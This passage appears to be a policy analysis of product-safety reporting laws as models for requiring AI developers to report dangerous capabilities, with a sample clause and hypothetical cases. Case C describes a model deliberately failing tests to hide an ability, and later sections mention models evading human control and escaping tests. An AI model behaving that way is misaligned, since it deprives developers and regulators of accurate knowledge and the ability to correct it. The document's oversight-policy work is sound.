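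Companies do not have to report information that they know the EPA already has, that comes entirely from published science or the news, or that only confirms a well-established effect.

### Vehicles

Under the U.S. Code, a vehicle manufacturer must notify the government and owners if it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), a rule from the U.S. road safety regulator, requires the manufacturer to report the defect within five working days of that decision.

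A manufacturer must report a defect even if it has caused no crash, but it can delay the report by taking a long time to decide that the defect exists. The report must include a dated chronology of the warranty claims and other information behind that decision, which discourages delay to some extent. Congress also created a second system that does not depend on such a decision. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) implemented it by requiring manufacturers to send the agency early-warning information about *potential* defects.

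### Medical devices

American medical device manufacturers must report certain malfunctions even when nobody was harmed. For example, an infusion pump that stops while a nurse is watching may not hurt the patient, but the same failure could hurt a later one. The rule, in the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, covers a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The manufacturer must report within 30 days of becoming aware of information that reasonably suggests such a malfunction has occurred.

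Under the US medical-device reporting rule, a report is required before any injury only if the device has malfunctioned, which rapath's *21 CFR Part 803* summarises as failing to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The rule is a poor template for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, because a model that carries out a cyberattack on request may not be malfunctioning.

The AI Act's 2021 proposal shared the phrase "might have led or might lead" with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That regulation also requires an incident for reporting, but it defines "incident" to include undesirable side-effects and inadequate information from the manufacturer, as well as malfunctions.

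### Software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and hardware that connects to a device or network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Article 14, as published on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. An incident can be severe if it is capable of weakening a product's protection of important data, even if it has caused no damage.

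A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Recital 68 adds that manufacturers should not have to report flaws found through good-faith testing. The Linux flaw Sean Heelan found with o3 is an example. Manufacturers and anyone else may report such flaws voluntarily, along with near misses.

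EU legislators considered making it compulsory to report flaws that nobody had exploited, and chose not to. This makes the Cyber Resilience Act the best counterexample to the idea that safety laws generally require early warnings. One good reason for caution is that a register of unfixed flaws is valuable to attackers, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) points out. Even when a report is compulsory, authorities may delay sharing its details with their counterparts in other countries.

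The Act is stricter about old products. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the reporting duties cover products already on the market. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the duties continue after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, though the manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for problems. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not end its reporting duties by retiring a model that people can still download.

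### The regimes side by side

The vehicle rule has a defect trigger, the chemical rule has an information trigger, and the device and software rules have event triggers. Consumer-product law has both a defect trigger and a broader trigger for unreasonable risk. Medical devices have two rows in the table because the American and EU rules differ.

| Regime | Trigger | Knowledge standard | Deadline | Who reports | Confidentiality | Penalty |
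|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products (US) | Defect that could create a substantial hazard, unreasonable risk of serious injury, or breach of a standard | Information reasonably supports the conclusion; includes what due care would reveal | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate | Manufacturers, importers, distributors, retailers | Usually confidential until staff make a preliminary finding | Civil, up to about $17 million for related violations; criminal if wilful |
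| Chemicals (US) | Information about a substantial risk | Information reasonably supports the conclusion; any employee able to appreciate it | 30 days; at once in an emergency | Manufacturers, importers, processors, distributors | Limited; the EPA can publish health and safety data | Civil; possible prosecution |
| Vehicles (US) | Safety-related defect or breach of a standard | The manufacturer or regulator determines that it exists | 5 working days | Vehicle and equipment manufacturers, importers | Largely public; owners receive notice | Civil, can exceed $100 million for related violations |
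| Medical devices (US) | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | Information reasonably suggests it | 30 days | Manufacturers; importers and hospitals have related duties | Public database, with redactions | Civil or criminal |
| Medical devices (EU) | Incident that led, might have led or might lead to serious harm | Awareness of the incident and at least a reasonably possible causal link | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | Manufacturers | Protection for trade secrets and personal data | Set by each member state |
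| Software (EU) | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Awareness; reliable evidence of exploitation | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, then a final report | Manufacturers; some open-source organisations | Restricted sharing, which authorities may delay | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

### How well companies comply

In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of violating the chemical rule by failing to report what it knew about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. Test results from 1981 showed that PFOA had passed from at least one pregnant worker to her fetus, and by 1991 the company also had evidence of the chemical in public drinking water. DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a civil penalty of $10.25 million and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects.

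The EPA did not have to prove that PFOA had made the worker or her child ill. But it did not receive the 1981 results until about 20 years later, from a lawyer who was suing the company. A reporting duty is hard to enforce when only the company has the information.

DuPont was probably not unusual in failing to report. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap penalties for companies that searched their files for studies they should already have reported. By 1996 the programme had led to settlements with 123 companies, according to OMB.report. This suggests that under-reporting was common more than a decade after the duty began, but because the companies volunteered, the figure can't be used to estimate what share of all companies had failed to report.

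There is less evidence of over-reporting. The Consumer Product Safety Commission urges firms to report when in doubt, which must produce some unnecessary reports. The 49 companies and associations that commented on the EPA's 1993 proposals wanted clearer limits on which chemical releases to report, and the agency later widened its exemptions to avoid duplicate reports. According to the Federal Register, an initial notice takes an average of 27 hours to prepare. That would be a small burden for a large AI developer unless it had to file hundreds of notices.

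### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A dangerous capability may not be a defect. Customers may pay for a model because it finds flaws in software, and the same skill helps an attacker. The Consumer Product Safety Commission gives the similar example of a knife, whose sharp blade can seriously injure someone but is not a defect because the knife would be useless without it.

A product can still be defective even if it works as designed. In another of the Commission's examples, a kite made of electrically conductive material is defective because it could touch a power line, even though the material is part of what makes it beautiful. The Commission weighs a product's usefulness against its risk, among other factors. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer could nearly always argue that its usefulness outweighs its risk, as with the knife.

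Harm from a model may also depend on a criminal misusing it. The consumer rules cover foreseeable misuse, and the American device rules count injuries caused by user error, according to LegalFix's copy of the definitions. But both sets of rules mainly address careless or mistaken people, not people who intend to kill. The chemical rule concerns exposure, regardless of motive. The Cyber Resilience Act covers malicious actors, but it requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability only after a malicious actor has used it in an attack.

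None of the five regimes is therefore a direct precedent for requiring a company to report that its product could help a future criminal. Legislators would have to extend the principle of reporting before injury to cover such cases. The best reason to do so is that a single misuse of a model could kill a very large number of people, in which case a report after the first attack would come too late.

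The last difficulty is that toxicologists have established methods for testing chemicals, while no accepted test settles what an AI model can do, and results can depend heavily on how testers elicit the model's abilities. But the chemical rule does not require scientific certainty, and its treatment of weaker evidence could also apply to AI. A model that correctly answers written questions about pathogens is a bit like a chemical that damages cells in a dish. The result is worrying, but a developer could reasonably look for supporting evidence before reporting it. An experiment in which novices do much better laboratory work with the model's help would be more like an animal study, and should usually be enough on its own to require a report.

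### Why the chemical rule fits best

Section 8(e) covers new information about a product already in use, and a capability finding is information of this kind. The rule doesn't require a defect, malfunction or attack, so nobody has to settle whether a model is working as designed. Evidence from experiments also counts, and many dangerous capabilities will be discovered that way.

The closest alternative to the chemical rule is the unreasonable-risk provision of consumer-product law, which does not require a defect either. But firms applying it must consider how useful the product is and whether safer options exist. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could honestly conclude that its model's benefits justify the risk and never report the finding. The chemical rule requires the company to report first, and the government can consider the benefits when it decides what to do.

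Three parts of the chemical rule would need to change. The EPA can publish most of what companies report, which would be dangerous for a notice about biological weapons, so the sample clause below takes its confidentiality rule from the Cyber Resilience Act. Thirty days is also too long when anyone with an internet connection may be able to use the capability, so the clause allows ten, close to the time consumer-product law gives companies to investigate. Finally, the clause drops the exemption for published studies, because officials could easily miss an important paper among the many published about AI, and the developer is better placed to judge whether the paper is right.

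### A sample clause

> A person who, in the course of business, has released a frontier model or a modified version of one must notify the Office on obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the released model can (a) give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or (b) without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or evade human control in a way that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This duty applies whether or not the model has harmed anyone or is working as designed. In judging what a model can do, the person must disregard filters and refusals, and must consider any tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning that users could realistically employ. A person obtains information when an employee or contractor able to appreciate its significance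 receives it, and is also treated as having any information that checking a credible warning with due care would have revealed. The notice is due within 10 days, or within 24 hours if there are signs that someone is preparing to use the ability to cause harm. The person may look for supporting evidence during that time but may not wait for conclusive proof. No notice is due if the person knows that the Office already has the information, has only confirmed an ability of the same model that the person has already described to the Office, or, in a case under (a), can identify a public source, other than a foundation model, that gives substantially the same help. The Office must keep the notice confidential. A notice is not an admission of fault and need not explain how to reproduce the ability.

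Under paragraph 3, a developer cannot avoid a notice by pointing to its safeguards, though it can describe them in the notice. On its own, paragraph 3 would require notices about many of the strongest models, whose developers already know they are dangerous without safeguards. Exclusion 6(b) limits the duty to new information. If a developer told the Office at release that a model could carry out major cyberattacks, it would not have to report every test that confirmed this.

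### Cases A to D under the clause

**Case A** requires a notice, although it is not an incident under any of the three current laws. If the researchers' letter about the biological weapon contains full transcripts, the information probably supports the conclusion on day 0, and the notice is due on day 10. If the letter is vague, the developer must check it with due care. In the earlier timeline, the developer reproduces some of the steps on day 6, which would make day 16 the latest defensible deadline. The developer cannot wait for the full reproduction on day 21. Uncertainty about how much of the help was already public does not justify a delay either, because exclusion 6(c) applies only if the developer can name the source.

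In **Case B**, the result of the cyberattack test reaches employees who understand it, so the deadline is normally ten days later. Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office might wait until the ninth week. The developer could again object that the test network had no defenders. This would be reasonable if the network was a simple exercise, but not if it closely resembled a company's real systems. The developer can use the ten days to run a harder test.

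In **Case C**, the clause applies only if the hidden ability is on the list. If it is, the developer must report it whether or not the model failed its tests on purpose. Deliberate failure is the hardest question under the state laws, and the clause avoids it. In the earlier timeline, the developer confirms the ability on day 6, so the notice would be due no later than day 16, before the developer can prove deliberate failure on day 21. If the ability is not on the list, the state rules on deception might still apply.

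In **Case D**, the company that fine-tuned the open-weight model must report a listed ability, even though it is probably not a frontier developer. The original developer must also report it after learning of the derivative, unless it knows the Office already has the information. It does not matter whether the fine-tuning added the ability or brought it out, because users can cheaply fine-tune the original model in the same way.

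The clause would not apply to a hobbyist who publishes a modified version of a model for free. The EPA accepts voluntary "For Your Information" reports from people its chemical reporting rule doesn't cover, and an AI office could accept similar reports.

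## Whether the law should require reports of capabilities

A duty like the one in the sample clause would require developers to report Cases A and B, which current incident laws do not cover. Whether legislators should create one depends on what an authority could do with the reports and how companies would react.

### The case for a duty

The main argument for requiring reports is that they give early warning. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) lists steps governments can take once they know about a dangerous capability, such as protecting the computers that run the electricity grid, asking DNA synthesis companies to screen orders better, and checking whether other companies' models have the same ability. The developer in Case A, whose model helps with a biological weapon, can add a filter to its own model but can't screen DNA orders or fix a competitor's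 model.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this plan works only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get access to a model that has it. After release, attackers can often get access. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company finds a hacking ability before release and government agencies use the model to find and patch flaws in infrastructure, so an adversary that builds a similar model a year later achieves very little. In Case B the model is already on sale, and an attacker might soon discover the same ability. Defenders would have to act much faster, and a report would probably prevent less harm than one made before release. It could still be very useful for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies and preparing defences is almost the only option left.

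A reporting duty would also spread knowledge that one company may otherwise keep to itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that people often learn what a model can do only after its training or even its deployment, so a regulator can't rely on what it knew at release. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that defenders' knowledge should not depend on a single firm choosing to disclose it. That argument mainly concerns attacks carried out with AI, but it applies with more force to Case B, because an attack has a victim who may report it and a laboratory result has none.

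California's legislators have already endorsed these aims. Besides mentioning capabilities that "emerge", the findings in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) connect public trust with "increased awareness of" frontier AI capabilities and describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment. A duty to report capabilities would therefore serve aims the state already supports, though this doesn't show that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

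### Trivial reports and vague thresholds

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. Companies facing a vague duty may report everything to avoid a penalty, and an office that receives thousands of unimportant reports may overlook an important one. Companies may also report too little if they fear that some reports will fall outside the law's protections.

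The objection that there would be too many reports is weak against a duty limited to new information about a short list of capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and estimated that an office with 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle them. As a rough check, ten companies that each reported every quarter in six areas of risk would produce 240 reports a year. Models have become much more capable since 2024, so more of them would now cross any fixed threshold, but a duty this narrow should keep the total manageable.

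Setting the thresholds is the harder problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) supports mandatory capability reports, but concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that their results are difficult to translate into a level of risk.

A threshold for reporting can be less precise than one for banning a model, because a mistaken report wastes some hours of work rather than taking a useful product off the market. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a hypothetical government-led project, accordingly recommends reporting capabilities well before their risks become unacceptable. It also recommends specifying exactly which capabilities to report and which evaluations should detect them.

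Both recommendations have drawbacks. Lower thresholds bring back some of the trivial reports, and a model may be dangerous in a way that none of the named evaluations measures. Some experts whom O'Brien and colleagues consulted also warned that small improvements, each too small to report, can add up to a serious danger. The objection about thresholds therefore remains strong, but it is more a reason to let an agency revise them, as New York's office might be able to do under its rulemaking power, than a reason to have no reporting duty.

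### Leaks of hazardous information

A register listing which released models can help with which weapons would be useful to attackers even if it contained no instructions. Companies also worry that a leak would expose trade secrets or damage their reputation.

SB 53 already has some protections that lawmakers could extend to reports of capabilities. It exempts reports from the public-records law, and the text published by Counsel Stack requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before they pass reports on. A capability report could name the model and the type of danger but omit the method, which would stay in the company's files for a few cleared officials to inspect.

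None of this would stop a skilled hacker or a careless official. A leak about a released model could be especially harmful, because attackers not knowing about the capability may be the only thing protecting the public. This risk is a strong reason to keep notices short and recipients few, but a weaker reason to reject the duty to report, since the company's own files can leak too and attackers may discover the capability themselves.

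### A reason to test less

A law that requires companies to report dangerous capabilities could discourage them from looking, because a company that never looks has nothing to report. Companies may have other reasons not to look. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a tester who gets a model to infer nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties, and that confirming that a model's design for an illegal drug works might require making the drug.

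Adding only a reporting duty to the two state laws could well discourage voluntary testing, since neither law appears to require new tests of a model after its release. Legislators could pair the reporting duty with a duty to test. The EU already requires providers to evaluate their models, so this objection is weaker there.

Lawmakers could also give liability protection to developers that disclose capabilities, as *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends. The protection should be narrow, because otherwise a company could report a capability, keep selling the model without safeguards and claim immunity if someone died. A law could prevent a report from being used as an admission of fault but still allow claims over what the company did afterward.

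A company that avoids testing may still learn of the danger from outside researchers, but they rarely have the access or computing power of the developer's own staff. This seems the most serious objection for California and New York, because a badly designed duty could leave the authorities knowing less than they do now.

### Overlap with existing duties

In the two states, the fact that companies already publish frameworks and assess risks is a weak objection to requiring reports of capabilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation observes that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a company could in effect declare that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks".

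Voluntary promises to inform governments do not fill this gap in the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored a framework with the same wording as Google's only 50% for information-sharing, because terms such as "may" and "aim to" are too vague.

The objection is stronger in the EU, because signatories of the Code of Practice may already have to update their Model Reports after a finding. A separate notice would repeat part of that work. The EU could get most of the benefit by adding a deadline for a short initial warning and extending it to providers that have not signed the Code.

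### California's proposals after the break-ins

The 2026 break-ins led to several proposals to strengthen SB 53. They would mostly add kinds of event to the law, not capability findings.

On 21 August, OpenAI proposed that SB 53 cover models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The proposal would define such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential data.

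The word "could" means that the definition does not require actual harm. A lawyer might argue that it covers Case B, because a model that breaks into a realistic test network has shown conduct that could defeat a real company's defences. But OpenAI was responding to models that escaped from tests, and its proposal concerns models before release. The definition would not cover Case A, where the danger is a biological weapon.

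In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists proposals to "expand safety incident reporting", let the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

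The announcement does not define the additional incidents or mention a duty to report capabilities. The testing requirement may matter more here, because an independent tester could discover a new capability after release. Whether the state would learn of it depends on whom the tester must inform. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

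Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the most detailed proposal, Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), on 7 December. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), AB 1 would require loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer to be reported within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. It would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers.

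AB 1 would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). This would make it easier to show that a model's deception had increased catastrophic risk, as in Case C. It could also help whistleblowers, who would no longer have to judge whether a capability might kill dozens of people.

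Even with a lower threshold, a capability would not count as an incident. In Case A nobody has died, and in Case B the developer never lost control of the model. An embedded evaluator might learn of the capability in either case, so AB 1's provision for embedded evaluators could be more useful here than its expanded definition of an incident.

Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it and wants more companies to have to report incidents, Lost Coast Outpost reports. Covering more companies would not change what they have to report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener also thinks Newsom should have signed the broader SB 1047. Even that bill would have required reports only of incidents that increased the risk of harm.

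In a Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors urge California to ensure that the government receives enough information about "serious incidents". This recommendation, too, is about events. But they also argue more broadly that policymakers need more evidence about AI's capabilities and risks before they can choose good rules. Capability notices would provide such evidence.

R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* opposes further state regulation and argues that Congress should set national policy to protect commerce between states. The argument is about who should regulate, so it does not count against a federal duty to report capabilities.

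### Federal preemption

Congress could override whatever California adopts. The draft Great American AI Act would block, for three years, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft. If the FRONTIER Act or any other bill has not passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

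The draft is more likely to override AB 1's rules on testing before release than a duty to report capabilities. A state could argue that a duty to report new evidence about a released model regulates a product on the market, not its development. Developers would reply that they find such evidence through the same research that produces their models. The FRONTIER Act would be a more direct obstacle because it would override state rules on incident reporting, though a report of a capability might not count as an incident report. For now, federal law does not prevent California from adopting either the testing rules or a duty to report capabilities.

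### Disclosure through a government coordinator

Legislators could also leave incident law unchanged and create a separate channel for reporting dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues base their proposal for such a channel on a cybersecurity practice in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

Under the plan, developers would have a legal deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities they find, and anyone else, including outside researchers, could report them voluntarily. Reports would go to a coordinator, preferably a US government office, which would sort them and pass the important ones to groups of agencies and companies able to respond.

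In Case A, the researchers would tell both the developer and the coordinator. The coordinator could alert health officials, who could work with DNA synthesis companies while the developer repaired its filters. Nobody would need to decide whether the finding was an "incident" or whether the developer had broken a rule.

The United States has tried a limited reporting requirement. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required companies to give the Commerce Department certain test results on powerful models. The order relied on a power previously used for limited surveys of the defence industry, and O'Brien and colleagues doubted that this power could support a permanent reporting system. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A statute would give a new system a firmer legal basis and prevent a president from revoking it by executive order.

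A reporting requirement would also need agencies that can act on the reports. Health and cybersecurity agencies have obvious roles, but no existing agency clearly handles models that deceive their developers or escape human control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) identifies companies' promises to notify governments as another source of early warning, but their vague wording makes them a poor substitute for a legal duty to report.

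### Sharing among companies

The Frontier Model Forum offers a faster but narrower way to share information about capabilities. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found it unclear whether members would share test results through the Forum, because members feared losing intellectual property and breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Members have since agreed to share information about "capabilities of concern".

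If the developer in Case B warned the other members, their specialists could check their own models within days, and they would probably understand the technical details better than most officials. But companies outside the Forum might hear nothing, and the arrangement does not require anyone to tell a government, so it complements a public reporting duty but does not replace it.
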